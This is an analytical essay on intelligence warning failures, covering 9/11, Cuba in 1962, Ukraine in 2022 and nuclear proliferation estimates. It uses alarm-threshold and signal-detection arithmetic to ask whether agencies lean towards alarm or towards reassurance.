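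In 2001, analysts had to divide their time among hijacked aircraft, truck bombs, boats, attacks on embassies and chemical weapons. This weakens the charge of poor imagination, because the Commission asks why nobody worked through the one scenario that came true.

The hindsight objection is much less effective against the charge of poor management. In December 1999, less than a month before the meeting in Malaysia, the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had reminded every field office of its duty to put suspected terrorists on the watchlist. The CIA Office of Inspector General could therefore judge officers by a rule they already had, without relying on what Mihdhar and Hazmi did later. The office still blamed excessive workload and unclear responsibilities as well as mismanagement.

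That same month, Jordan arrested 16 al-Qaeda terrorists, and an American customs officer caught Ressam bringing explosives across the Canadian border. The FBI shared information it normally kept to itself, and local police and airport managers received warnings. The government could evidently mobilise at home, but it did so after television news had covered the arrests widely, and when people already feared computer failures at the turn of the millennium. In the summer of 2001 there were no such widely covered arrests and no similar public fear.

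### Dahl's comparison with attacks that failed

Most studies of surprise attacks examine only those that succeeded. *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), by Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, also examines some that failed. Dahl compares Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway in 1942, where the Americans surprised the Japanese. He also compares the 1998 bombings of American embassies in East Africa and the attacks of 2001 with a foiled 1993 plot to bomb New York landmarks. He concludes that prevention requires both a precise tactical warning and a recipient willing to believe it and act on it.

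According to Sculerati's review of *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Dahl thinks the main difficulty in military cases is persuading commanders. Admiral Chester Nimitz listened to his intelligence officers before Midway, whereas commanders in 1941 were not receptive to warnings of a carrier raid on Hawaii. In terrorist cases, Dahl gives equal weight to a lack of specific intelligence.

Dahl's best evidence that officials can quickly become more receptive to warnings is the New York plot of 1993. Extremists bombed the World Trade Center that February, and a few months later the agencies that had failed to stop them foiled a second group. The FBI had an informant among the plotters and arrested them while they were mixing fuel and fertiliser. In his brief for the Belfer Center, Dahl says the earlier bombing had pushed the police to look for similar groups and made senior officials more willing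 to listen. Because the same organisations failed and then succeeded, he doubts that reorganising them is the remedy.

A larger sample supports the same conclusion. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, collected 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets between 1987 and October 2010, 103 of them planned or aimed mainly within the United States. He counted a plot as unsuccessful if nobody carried it out, or if it killed none of its intended victims and caused no significant destruction. Most failed because of ordinary police work and domestic intelligence, such as informants and tips from the public, rather than because an analyst pieced together scattered clues.

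Dahl acknowledges that this sample cannot show why some plots are foiled and others succeed, because it contains no successful attacks, and police may have had informants close to those too. He also relied on public sources, which omit many secret successes and may include plots that were little more than talk. The foiled plots may also have been easier to detect. In a later count of 230 unsuccessful plots in the United States since September 2001, Dahl found only 28 that foreign terrorist organisations had directed, as al-Qaeda directed the hijackings. Dahl's book does compare successes with failures, but it covers few cases, and Sculerati points out that it omits terrorist attacks on military targets such as the USS Cole, a destroyer that al-Qaeda bombed in 2000.

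Receptivity is also hard to measure separately from the result. A historian who knows that Nimitz acted on the warning he received will naturally describe him as receptive. A proper test would need evidence of a client's attitude from before the decision, such as earlier warnings he had accepted or rejected.

Dahl is right that the agencies lacked precise intelligence about the 2001 plot, but he distinguishes too sharply between collecting information and connecting it. The CIA had the names of two hijackers. If it had shared them with the FBI, agents might have followed the two men and collected new information about the flight training and the other plotters.

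Events that summer also suggest that clients can act on imprecise warnings when they know what to do. The Fifth Fleet left Bahrain without knowing the date or target of an attack. A member of Clarke's staff told the 9/11 Commission that agencies working overseas had a "playbook" for such threats, while domestic agencies had none and were never told to write one. Another reason for the difference, according to Sculerati, is that military commanders are used to deciding under uncertainty, while police officers look for evidence that will stand up in court and may discard the rest.

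### Reassured about the wrong things

Davis is broadly right that officials believed the strategic warning but failed to protect the country. That verdict leaves out how they reassured themselves about where and how the attack would happen. When a report gave no location, they presumed the target was overseas. Attorney General John Ashcroft assumed the FBI was doing whatever was necessary and did not ask what that was. The FAA told airlines that suicide hijackings were possible but added that "fortunately" no group seemed to be thinking of them.

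Presuming that the targets were overseas was reasonable in April, because most reports that named a place named one abroad. It was complacent by August, after the call about an attack in the United States, a CIA report in June that al-Qaeda was sending recruits there, and the president's brief. FBI headquarters was complacent about Moussaoui in a narrower sense. It had legal reasons to doubt that it could get a warrant, but no grounds for telling its Minneapolis office that the attack the office feared would not happen.

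Part of the failure was in analysis. The CIA's inspector general found that the agency had paid limited attention to the United States as a target and had not examined the use of aircraft as weapons. A few months before the attacks, the person who had headed analysis at the Counterterrorist Center until 1999 wrote that it would be a mistake to redefine counterterrorism around "catastrophic" terrorism.

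The failure before 11 September is weak evidence that analysts generally lean towards reassurance. On the main question, whether al-Qaeda was about to attack, the CIA's analysts were more alarmed than many of the people they served. Two officials at the Counterterrorist Center considered resigning so that they could warn the public. The worst errors, such as leaving two names off a watchlist, came from overwork and confusion about who was responsible, and an agency inclined to exaggerate threats could have made them too. The same intelligence community soon overestimated the threat from Iraq's weapons. Arms Control Wonk's *Failures of Intelligence* (2014) treats these as separate types of error and describes the 2001 error as a failure to put the available intelligence together in time.

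## When does a miss or a false alarm show bias?

American intelligence agencies failed to prevent the attacks of 2001 and soon afterwards overestimated Iraq's weapons. An agency can make both kinds of error without leaning towards either. Evidence of an attack is usually ambiguous, so the agency has to decide how much of it to demand before it warns. If it demands less, it will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. To show bias, a critic has to know how much evidence the agency should have demanded.

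### The alarm threshold

The right alarm threshold depends on how much harm each error does. Let *p* be the probability of an attack, given the evidence. Let *F* be the harm from a false alarm, including the expense of mobilising, the disruption and any risk of provoking the other side. Let *M* be the extra harm that an attack does because nobody warned of it. *M* is usually less than the total harm from the attack, because some of the damage would have happened even with a warning. If a warning could not have reduced the damage at all, *M* is zero.

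An agency that warns risks a false alarm, at an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. An agency that stays silent risks a miss, at an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Warning is the cheaper choice when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The fraction on the right is the alarm threshold. If the two errors are equally harmful, it is one half, and the agency should warn only when an attack is more likely than not. If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold falls to one tenth. By this formula, Grabo's 10 per cent chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor would have justified dispersing the fleet if a surprise raid would do more than nine times as much harm as a needless dispersal.

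### A thousand tense periods

An invented example shows how many false alarms a sensible agency may raise. Suppose a country goes through 1,000 tense periods with a rival, which attacks in 20 of them. Certain signs, such as cancelled leave and movements of fuel, appear before 80 per cent of the attacks and in 10 per cent of the 980 periods without an attack.

| | Attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
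| **Signs appear** | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| **No signs appear** | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The chance of an attack is 16 in 114, or 14 per cent, when the signs appear and less than half of 1 per cent when they do not. If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for warning is 1/21, or about 5 per cent, so the agency should warn whenever it sees the signs. It will catch 16 attacks, miss 4 and raise 98 false alarms. Six of every seven warnings will be false, because attacks are so rare that even fairly reliable signs appear more often in quiet periods than before attacks.

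The policy is still worthwhile. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a miss as 20, the agency's errors add up to 98 + (4 × 20) = 178 units, whereas an agency that never warned would miss all 20 attacks, for a total of 400. Yet the silent agency would be right in 98 per cent of the periods, and the one that warned in only 90 per cent. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, rejects the percentage of correct judgements as a measure of performance because it depends so heavily on the base rate.

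With these signs, warning is right only if a miss is more than about six times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who thinks a miss is three times as bad could call the agency alarmist while agreeing with it about the evidence in the table.

### Equal skill, different errors

McClelland's method, signal detection theory, grew out of wartime work on radar. It separates an observer's ability to tell real signals from noise from his readiness to raise the alarm. One measure of ability is

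*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of attacks that the agency warned of, and the false alarm rate is the share of quiet periods in which it warned. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean. For the agency in the example, *d′* is 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. An agency with the same *d′* might demand stronger evidence and so warn in only 1 per cent of quiet periods. On the theory's usual assumptions, it would warn of about 42 per cent of attacks.

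| | Agency with a low threshold | Agency with a high threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 16 | about 8 |
| Attacks missed | 4 | about 12 |
| False alarms | 98 | about 10 |
| Cost if a miss costs 20 false alarms | 178 | about 250 |
| Cost if a miss costs 5 false alarms | 118 | about 70 |

The two agencies are equally good at reading the evidence, but a critic who counted false alarms would call the first alarmist, and one who counted misses would call the second complacent. Which agency serves its client better depends on how harmful a miss is. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) makes the same point with two imaginary forecasters who judge whether authoritarian regimes are stable.

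Researchers in this field call an observer's readiness to warn "response bias", but a low threshold for warning is reasonable when misses do great harm. In the ordinary sense, an agency is biased if its threshold does not suit the harm that misses and false alarms would do to its client, or if the probabilities it gives do not fit the evidence. A critic cannot detect either kind of bias by counting errors. Suppose two agencies warn on exactly the same signs, but one tells its client that the chance of attack is 14 per cent, as the evidence supports, and the other says 60 per cent. Their misses and false alarms will be identical, although only the second has exaggerated. To tell them apart, a critic must compare their stated probabilities with a long run of outcomes, which is how researchers measure calibration.

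A critic also needs to know how many needless mobilisations the client was willing to accept to avoid one surprise. That is a political choice, and Tetlock and Mellers want agencies to keep such value judgements separate from their estimates of probability. An agency that sets the threshold for warning without telling its client has made that choice for the client, even if it has read the evidence perfectly.

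McClelland suggests that a notorious error of one kind makes the opposite error more likely. In May 1987 an Iraqi fighter fired two missiles at the American warship *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The Americans had tracked the aircraft but not judged it hostile. In July 1988 another American warship, the *Vincennes*, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland thinks the first disaster probably made commanders in the Gulf more willing to fire. He gives the attacks of 2001 and the error about Iraq as another example.

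Experiments support the general idea, since people change their thresholds when the consequences of errors change. The idea fits the warships better than it fits Iraq. A lower threshold would explain why analysts warned on weak evidence, but it would not explain why the American estimate of October 2002 stated as fact that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, because analysts can lower their threshold for warning without overstating the probability.

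### The cost of crying wolf

The formula treats each warning as a separate decision, but clients remember earlier false alarms and may ignore a later valid warning. A delay in an expected attack can have the same effect. Grabo says that in Korea in 1950, Chinese forces entered the war late and then held back their counteroffensive, which encouraged a false belief that they would not attack at all.

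Someone outside the agency can also become less trusted. After the Israeli alert of spring 1973, General Elazar complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, according to a note in *Analysis, War, and Decision*.

Lost trust matters most when some warnings rest on better evidence than others. Suppose that, of the 114 periods with signs in the example, 20 had strong signs and 94 had weak ones. Ten of the 20 and 6 of the 94 ended in an attack, so the chance of attack was 50 per cent after strong signs and about 6 per cent after weak ones. Both figures are above the 5 per cent threshold, so under the formula the agency should warn every time. Compared with never warning, warning only on strong signs would save 190 units of cost, and warning on all signs would save 222. But the larger saving depends on a client who heeds every warning. If the 94 weaker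 warnings led him to ignore more than about one warning in seven, the agency would do better to warn only on strong signs.

A client who doesn't know an agency's record can reasonably lose trust after a false alarm, because it is some evidence that the agency is poor at its job. If he already knows that six warnings in seven will be false, one more false alarm tells him almost nothing. An agency can reduce the loss of trust by giving a probability instead of announcing an attack, provided the client remembers the number afterwards. The client may also have his own reasons to be wary. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* points out that a policymaker who acts on a warning that proves wrong visibly loses political capital and damages his relationships.

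### The warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

In the winter of 2021–22, the United States told its allies that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine and made some of its intelligence public. Britain gave similar warnings. French and German officials were more doubtful, and some Europeans recalled US claims about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022.

The memory of the false alarm over Iraq in 2003 probably made some allies harder to persuade that Russia would invade Ukraine, but it does not explain why allies disagreed about the warning. Britain had also been wrong about Iraq, yet it expected the invasion. General Thierry Burkhard, the chief of the French defence staff, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that the Americans had been right. French intelligence had thought that conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options.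 An analyst who reasoned this way would have doubted the warning even if the Iraq war had never happened.

The warnings were correct, but they also did harm. In January 2022 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting his country's economy.

American agencies were right about the invasion but greatly overestimated the Russian army. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told members of Congress in early February that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Russian forces never took the city and withdrew from the surrounding region within six weeks of invading. General Scott Berrier, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators in March that he had been wrong to question the Ukrainians' will to fight.

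The French thus judged better how badly the war would go for Russia, while the Americans were better at predicting whether Russia would start it. These judgements may be connected, because an analyst who expects an easy victory will find an invasion plausible, while one who expects a ruinous war may assume that the invader expects it too and will hold back. An error about capability can therefore help an analyst forecast intentions correctly.

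The American overestimate exaggerated the danger to Kyiv, but it also made sending heavy weapons to Ukraine look like a waste. Whether such an error counts as too much alarm or too little depends on the decision the client has to make.

### Kent's defence of the 1962 Cuba estimate

The French argument about cost resembles the reasoning behind a famous American miss of the Cold War. On 19 September 1962 the American intelligence agencies issued an estimate on the Soviet military build-up in Cuba. It said the Soviet Union could gain considerable military advantage by putting medium- and intermediate-range missiles there, but called doing so "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". On 14 October an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

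Sherman Kent ran the CIA office that drafted national estimates. Kent's defence, in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), was that the analysts had weighed the evidence fairly and had very little of it. Observers in Cuba had sent more than a thousand reports in the six months before the photographs, but the CIA's inspector general later found only eight that could be related to offensive missiles. Kent thought that two or three of those should have made analysts stop and think, and none of them had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly shown that observers on the ground were mistaken.

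Lacking direct evidence, the analysts considered how the Soviet Union normally behaved. It had been cautious in earlier crises, and they assumed it knew how angry Americans were about a communist government in Cuba. Kent argued that a foreign leader is fairly predictable if he is sane, has to discuss his decisions with others, understands his country's interests and traditions, and is well informed. He said this approach had produced correct estimates in hundreds of cases. It failed over Cuba because the analysts "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

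Like Grabo, Kent rejected assuming the worst, partly because a client who believed such an estimate might be frightened into choosing a drastically wrong policy.

Kent was right that an estimate based on normal conduct will usually be correct. But clients most need a warning when a rival is about to do something abnormal, which is when this method fails. As Tetlock and Mellers put it, the United States doesn't spend tens of billions of dollars on intelligence to learn that history will probably stay on its present course. They also report that experts barely beat simple extrapolation in stable times or random guessing in turbulent ones. That finding supports Kent, because it suggests that no other method would reliably have caught the abnormal move.

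A more damaging objection concerns Kent's fourth condition, that the leader is well informed. Kent wondered whether the Soviet leaders had seen American setbacks at the Bay of Pigs, in Berlin and in Laos as signs of weakness. Those setbacks were public knowledge by September 1962. The analysts could have written that missiles were unlikely if Khrushchev understood how Washington would react, and that they were unsure whether he did. Davis treats this as a general weakness of expertise. Analysts know how things usually work, but that knowledge does not adequately cover unprecedented events or how a particular leader weighs risks.

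The estimate was also vague about probability. Kent recalled its judgement as "highly unlikely", which could mean a chance of 2 per cent or 15 per cent, and those figures might fall on opposite sides of a sensible threshold. In another article from the same year, quoted by McClelland, Kent urged analysts to talk "in terms of odds and chances". If the analysts meant about one chance in ten, the outcome hardly counts against them.

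Kent's claim that events partly vindicated his analysts is less convincing. He argued that they had understood the American mood correctly and that Khrushchev's retreat on 28 October showed he had misread it. But Khrushchev got an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret assurance that American missiles would leave Turkey. His gamble was extremely dangerous, but not so clearly a mistake that analysts could safely rule it out.

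John McCone, the director of the CIA, had felt intuitively that the missiles were on the way. Being right this time does not show that his judgement was generally better than Kent's, because we would also need to know how often his other hunches came true. Scoblic, in *Beacon and Warning*, looks beyond this case and calls the predictive record of Kent's office "decidedly mixed". He accuses Kent of hubris for believing that a science of prediction was within reach.

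Assuming that a leader will act sensibly can also lead analysts to overestimate a threat. In a Defense Media Network article, the intelligence scholar James Wirtz finds a similar "rationality bias" in the estimate of Iraq's weapons. Analysts saw Saddam Hussein obstructing inspectors despite the heavy political damage to himself, and thought that no rational leader would do so if he had nothing to hide. The same assumption led to a miss over Cuba and an overestimate over Iraq. Analysts who make this mistake are biased towards expecting sensible behaviour, which can be more or less dangerous than what a leader actually does.

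### Are such failures inevitable?

Kent thought that no agency could be sure of predicting a decision like Khrushchev's. Richard Betts extended the argument in *Analysis, War, and Decision*. He pointed to the ambiguity of the evidence and to the way reforms meant to prevent the next failure decay with time. A remedy for one error can also encourage another. In October 1973, American officials dismissed signs of war because analysts had judged war unlikely. Before a crisis in Cyprus in 1974, officials made the opposite mistake, paying too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to finished analysis. A rule that told officials to trust the analysts would have helped in 1974 but done harm in 1973.

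Betts had a similar doubt about reorganisation. He matched each reform proposed in Israel after the 1973 war with something the United States already had, yet American intelligence had also failed to foresee the war. This comparison is weaker than it looks because American analysts had relied on Israel's judgement, so the two failures were not independent.

Betts also doubted that letting rival experts argue before a leader would solve the problem, because debate strengthens wrong arguments as well as right ones, and a leader who is not an expert has trouble choosing between specialists who disagree. According to the CIA's review of his later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, he wants policymakers to accept that disasters will occasionally happen.

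The argument implies that accurate signals will always be somewhere in the system before a major failure, and that failures will still occur. *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024) describes this as a paradox.

The main reply to Betts is that agencies can reduce the number of failures even if some are inevitable. Suppose the analysts in the invented example learned to recognise better signs, which appeared before 90 per cent of attacks and in only 5 per cent of quiet periods. They would miss 2 attacks instead of 4 and raise 49 false alarms instead of 98. Greater skill can therefore reduce both errors, whereas moving the threshold reduces one by increasing the other. For this reason, Tetlock and Mellers want agencies to score their forecasts and use the scores to test their methods of selecting and training analysts.

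Betts could answer that nobody has shown how large this improvement would be. Tetlock and Mellers concede that their diagrams of possible gains are speculative, and that nobody knows how close the agencies already are to the limit of what is predictable. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman (2014), in *Assessing Estimative Accuracy*, quotes a scholar who asked how bad things were and answered, "The short answer is, no one knows." Betts has good grounds for saying that reform cannot abolish failure, but his examples do not show that agencies already fail as rarely as they can.

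Davis replies differently, arguing that the purpose of warning is to limit damage rather than to predict accurately, and that strategic warning can do this by persuading a government to strengthen its defences. Stronger defences reduce *M*. If a surprise attack did only 5 times as much harm as a false alarm, instead of 20 times, the threshold in the original example would rise to about 17 per cent. The signs in that example indicate a 14 per cent chance of attack, so the agency could stop warning on those signs, and its client would receive 98 fewer false alarms.

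## Do the counted records lean towards alarm or towards reassurance?

A few researchers have scored sets of security judgements, including the correct ones that lists of famous failures leave out. Their results do not all lean the same way. American analysts in the late 1950s expected far too many countries to seek nuclear weapons, but this tendency had almost gone by the 1960s. Researchers disagree about how well agencies tracked the progress of nuclear programmes. Canadian forecasts about the Middle East and Africa were mostly right, and the analysts could have stated them with more confidence.

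### Which countries would want a bomb?

Nicholas Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examined 199 American judgements from 1957 to 1966 about whether foreign governments wanted, or would come to want, nuclear weapons. The estimates looked ten years ahead by default. Miller marked a judgement correct if the analysts gave better than even odds to something that happened, or worse than even odds to something that did not. He took the outcomes from other scholars' records of which countries pursued nuclear weapons and when. He found that 78 per cent of the judgements were correct.

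Miller's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* separates predictions that a country would seek nuclear weapons from predictions that it would not. The error counts in this table are calculated from his percentages.

| | Predictions that a country would seek a bomb | False alarms | Predictions that it would not | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1957–58** | 32 | 18 | 11 | 4 |
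| **1960–66** | 51 | 8 | 105 | 13 |

In 1957–58 false alarms outnumbered misses by more than four to one. A low threshold for raising the alarm does not excuse this record, because the analysts had said that proliferation was more likely than not. More than half of their 32 predictions should therefore have come true, but only 14 did. The analysts were also far too confident, since only six of the 14 judgements they treated as certain in those two years were right.

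The analysts were alarmed about the wrong countries. They wrongly expected Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany to want nuclear weapons, and made this mistake at least twice for each country. But American intelligence was slow to detect Israel's weapons programme, and the government's atomic intelligence committee completed a post-mortem on that failure in January 1961.

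In 1960–66 the analysts had 13 misses and 8 false alarms. They had more misses because they made twice as many reassuring predictions as alarming ones, not because they had swung towards complacency. About 12 per cent of the reassuring predictions were wrong, compared with 16 per cent of the alarming ones.

The improvement came from better judgement, not from a higher threshold for predicting proliferation. If every wrong prediction of restraint concerned a country that did seek a bomb, the analysts of 1957–58 predicted proliferation in 14 of 18 judgements about countries that sought a bomb and 18 of 25 about countries that did not. Their *d′*, a measure of how well they told the two groups apart, was only about 0.2. In 1960–66 they predicted proliferation in 43 of 56 judgements about countries that sought a bomb and only 8 of 100 about countries that did not, for a *d′* of about 2.1. They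 still caught just over three-quarters of proliferators, but with far fewer false alarms. This is some evidence against Betts's pessimism about reform.

Miller credits the agencies with learning from their early failures, and his appendix tests several rival explanations. The United States began using spy satellites in 1959, but pointed them at countries such as China and India, while the estimates that improved were mainly about European allies and Japan. President Kennedy gave the spread of nuclear weapons a higher priority, but accuracy had already risen by 1960, before he took office. New people don't explain the change either, because Kent's board, which supervised the estimates, had as many veterans from 1957 in 1960 as it did in 1958, while the share of correct judgements rose from 56 to 92 per cent. Ruling out these explanations makes it more plausible that the analysts learned, but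 does not prove it.

The 199 judgements are not independent of one another. Five countries account for 86 of them, and one mistaken belief about West Germany could produce several errors. Miller also left out 54 judgements because words such as "could" and "might" made them impossible to score.

A broader survey agrees with his result for the 1950s. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, reviewed forecasts of the nuclear future made by intelligence agencies and independent experts since the start of the Cold War. Most were too pessimistic, especially those by the independent experts.

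### How close were they to getting one?

Judging a country's progress towards a bomb is different from predicting that it will want one. Alexander Bollfrass compared how well American, British, West German and East German intelligence tracked nuclear programmes during the Cold War. In an article for Good Authority, he writes that since the 1960s underestimates of a country's progress have been ten times as common as overestimates. He found that American and British estimates were right well over 90 per cent of the time, while continental European agencies were wrong half the time.

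The ten-to-one ratio is the strongest counted evidence for a lean towards reassurance, but the article does not give the number of estimates or a separate ratio for each government. Suppose each of the four governments had produced 100 estimates, and the Americans and the British were wrong in 5 each and the two German states in 50 each. The German agencies would account for 100 of the 110 errors, and we could infer little about the American or British agencies from the ratio. Bollfrass also gives the Cuban missile crisis as an example of an underestimate, but that mistake was about where an established nuclear power would put its missiles, not how quickly a country was building a bomb.

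Bollfrass's more detailed article, *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, gives a less one-sided picture. It examines what American, British and West German intelligence told their governments about India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. Clear overestimates were a minority. He tested whether analysts exaggerate when they think a country is in a nuclear arms race, and found some evidence of this for India but none for Argentina.

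In India's case, the same assumption led to errors in both directions. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, and analysts expected India to respond. A year later British intelligence said that India could make a weapon within 12 to 18 months of deciding to, which Bollfrass counts as an overestimate. By the early 1970s analysts were still watching for a threat from China or Pakistan that might push India to arm itself. They saw none, so they underestimated India's interest in a test. In August 1972 American analysts did give roughly even odds that India would explode a device within several years and call it peaceful. But they then paid less attention to India and gave no warning before it did so in May 1974. Afterwards they overestimated India's interest in building weapons.

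Argentina shows how an agency can overestimate a country's intentions while underestimating its capability. In the 1970s American analysts exaggerated Argentina's interest in nuclear explosives. But they seem to have missed the secret uranium enrichment plant that it began building in 1978 and announced in 1983, although the CIA later claimed to have known about it since 1981. Bollfrass found that analysts usually described both countries' current capabilities accurately but had much more trouble judging their intentions.

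Whether a prediction counts as an error can also depend on the scorer's rules. In 1969 a British report predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India tested a nuclear device five years and four months later. The prediction was literally correct, but that would hardly have reassured a minister who had relied on it.

### Why do the nuclear counts disagree?

Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Bollfrass. In *Misunderestimation* (2006), they examined American intelligence on 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. They found that the United States had overestimated these programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or judged them correctly. Montgomery later counted cases from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. According to Koch's *Weapons grade*, he found that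 the United States had overestimated nuclear capabilities in nine of the 16 countries, including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

| Study | Period | Unit | Subject of the judgements | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | 1957–58 | 43 American judgements | Intentions | Alarm |
| Miller | 1960–66 | 156 American judgements | Intentions | Little either way |
| Bollfrass, in Good Authority | Since the 1960s | Estimates by four governments | Mainly progress | Reassurance |
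| Bollfrass, on India and Argentina | 1960s–1980s | Estimates by three governments | Intentions and capability | Mixed |
| Montgomery and Mount | 1940s–1990s | 16 countries | Progress | Alarm |

Miller and Bollfrass can both be right because they cover different periods and subjects. The years in which Miller finds alarmism ended before the period Bollfrass's ratio covers. After 1960, Miller finds slightly more misses than false alarms, which is the same tendency as in Bollfrass's ratio but much weaker. An agency can also overestimate how many countries will want a bomb while underestimating the progress of those that are building one.

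Bollfrass and Montgomery disagree partly because they count in different units. Suppose an agency wrote 20 estimates on each of 16 countries, and its only errors were one exaggeration about each of nine countries. It would be right in 97 per cent of its estimates, but anyone who labelled each country by the agency's worst error would find nine of the 16 overestimated. The difference in units could explain why Bollfrass found a high rate of correct estimates and Montgomery a low one, but not why one found mostly underestimates and the other mostly overestimates.

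The choice of countries may matter too. Montgomery and Mount left out nine of the 25 states. If American intelligence had underestimated all nine, overestimates would no longer be in the majority. There is no evidence that it did, but overestimates in nine of 16 states are too small a majority to show that they were also more common in the states left out.

They also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Montgomery includes North Korea among the overestimates, partly because he doubted American claims in the early 2000s that it was enriching uranium. Bollfrass says American intelligence underestimated North Korea's ability to build nuclear weapons. In November 2010, soon after Montgomery presented his count, North Korea showed visiting Americans a hall of centrifuges for enriching uranium. The visit made North Korea a poor example of exaggeration, although it did not prove the earlier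 claims right about the programme's size or date.

Montgomery blames policy for many of the overestimates. He says that warnings about North Korea became more ominous as its relations with Washington worsened, and that estimates of the Soviet missile force varied with the outlook of the president who received them. The timing alone does not prove that policy distorted the intelligence on North Korea, since alarming intelligence could also have led to the harsher policy.

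The nuclear counts support a limited charge of alarmism. The best-documented lean is from 1957–58, when American analysts predicted that more countries would want the bomb than did. The evidence about countries' progress towards a bomb is too inconsistent to show that agencies lean towards alarm or reassurance.

### The Canadian forecasts

Nuclear estimates are a small part of an agency's work. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability in the internal versions of their reports, for example that it was "very unlikely [1/10]" that two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two experts from outside the analysts' division then checked what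 had happened.

The forecasts were on the right side of even odds 94 per cent of the time. They were also well calibrated, although the analysts were slightly underconfident. Mandel and Barnes calculated that the forecasts would have fitted events better if 75 per cent had been stated as 90 per cent, and 25 per cent as 10 per cent. Analysts were more underconfident on difficult subjects and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes attribute the underconfidence to a professional habit of caution among analysts, who have to defend their work to sceptical managers and clients.

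We can learn little from these results about whether the analysts leaned towards alarm or reassurance, because some forecasts were that an event would happen and others that it would not. A forecast of 90 per cent could mean that a war was very likely or that a peace agreement was very likely to hold. On average, the stated probabilities were within one percentage point of the share of forecasts that came true. But an analyst who overrated the chance of war in some forecasts and the chance of peace in others could have the same average.

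Underconfidence can lead analysts to exaggerate a danger or to understate it. An analyst who says an attack is 25 per cent likely when the true figure is 10 exaggerates the danger, and one who says 75 when the true figure is 90 understates it. Clients usually need to act even when the probability is well below one half, so exaggeration is more likely to change what they do.

Mandel and Barnes had to leave out many forecasts. About 16 per cent of the unconditional ones were worded too vaguely to be given a number, and a fifth of those with numbers had no clear outcome. As a check, they treated the vague forecasts as even odds, and the overall score remained good. It is less clear how far the result applies to other agencies. Jeffrey Friedman cites a study by Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner of 99 forecasts by American analysts. Those forecasts were overconfident on some subjects, underconfident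 on others and poorly calibrated overall.

### Officials who were too sure, and too ready to agree

Friedman's own study is much larger, but it covers intuitions rather than finished intelligence. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), he analyses 63,130 answers from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. They took his surveys between 2015 and 2023 while studying at four defence colleges. Each survey asked how likely it was that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most of the statements were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spent more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and some were forecasts.

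Statements that the officials gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true only 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. More than two-thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering "50 per cent" to every question. They knew which statements were more likely to be true, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Friedman found the same overconfidence in the forecasts, and among officials who answered in words such as "almost certain" instead of numbers.

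Overconfidence of this kind can push an estimate in either direction. An official who thinks an attack likely will overstate the danger, and one who thinks it unlikely will understate it. If outcomes given a 10 per cent chance happen a third of the time, a commander who relies on such estimates will often be surprised.

Friedman also found that the officials had a smaller lean towards believing whatever statement he put to them. To measure it, he wrote 280 questions in two opposite forms and gave each form to a random half of the group. One half might estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two forms should add up to 100 per cent, but they added up to 110 per cent on average, and to more than 100 per cent for 244 of the 280 questions.

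That amounts to about 5 percentage points too much belief in each statement. The other figures give a similar result. The officials overrated the statements they put at 90 per cent by 33 points and underrated those they put at 10 per cent by 22. These errors average 27.5 points, and half the difference between them is 5.5 points. On this rough calculation, overconfidence is about five times as large as the lean towards agreement.

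Friedman suggests that this lean may arise because people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or because they tend to agree with what they are asked to consider. He says it may contribute to threat inflation. In his example, American analysts concluded in 2002 that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, when they were for conventional rockets. Friedman thinks that asking how likely it was that Iraq was building nuclear weapons may have made this error worse. He advises analysts to compare several explanations instead of judging one.

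### The question can tilt the answer

Friedman connects his result to alarm, but the same bias could also produce reassurance. If officials tend to accept the statement they are asked to judge, they will overrate the danger when asked whether an adversary will attack and overrate their safety when asked whether it is deterred. This is an inference from Friedman's result, and he did not test it on warnings of attack.

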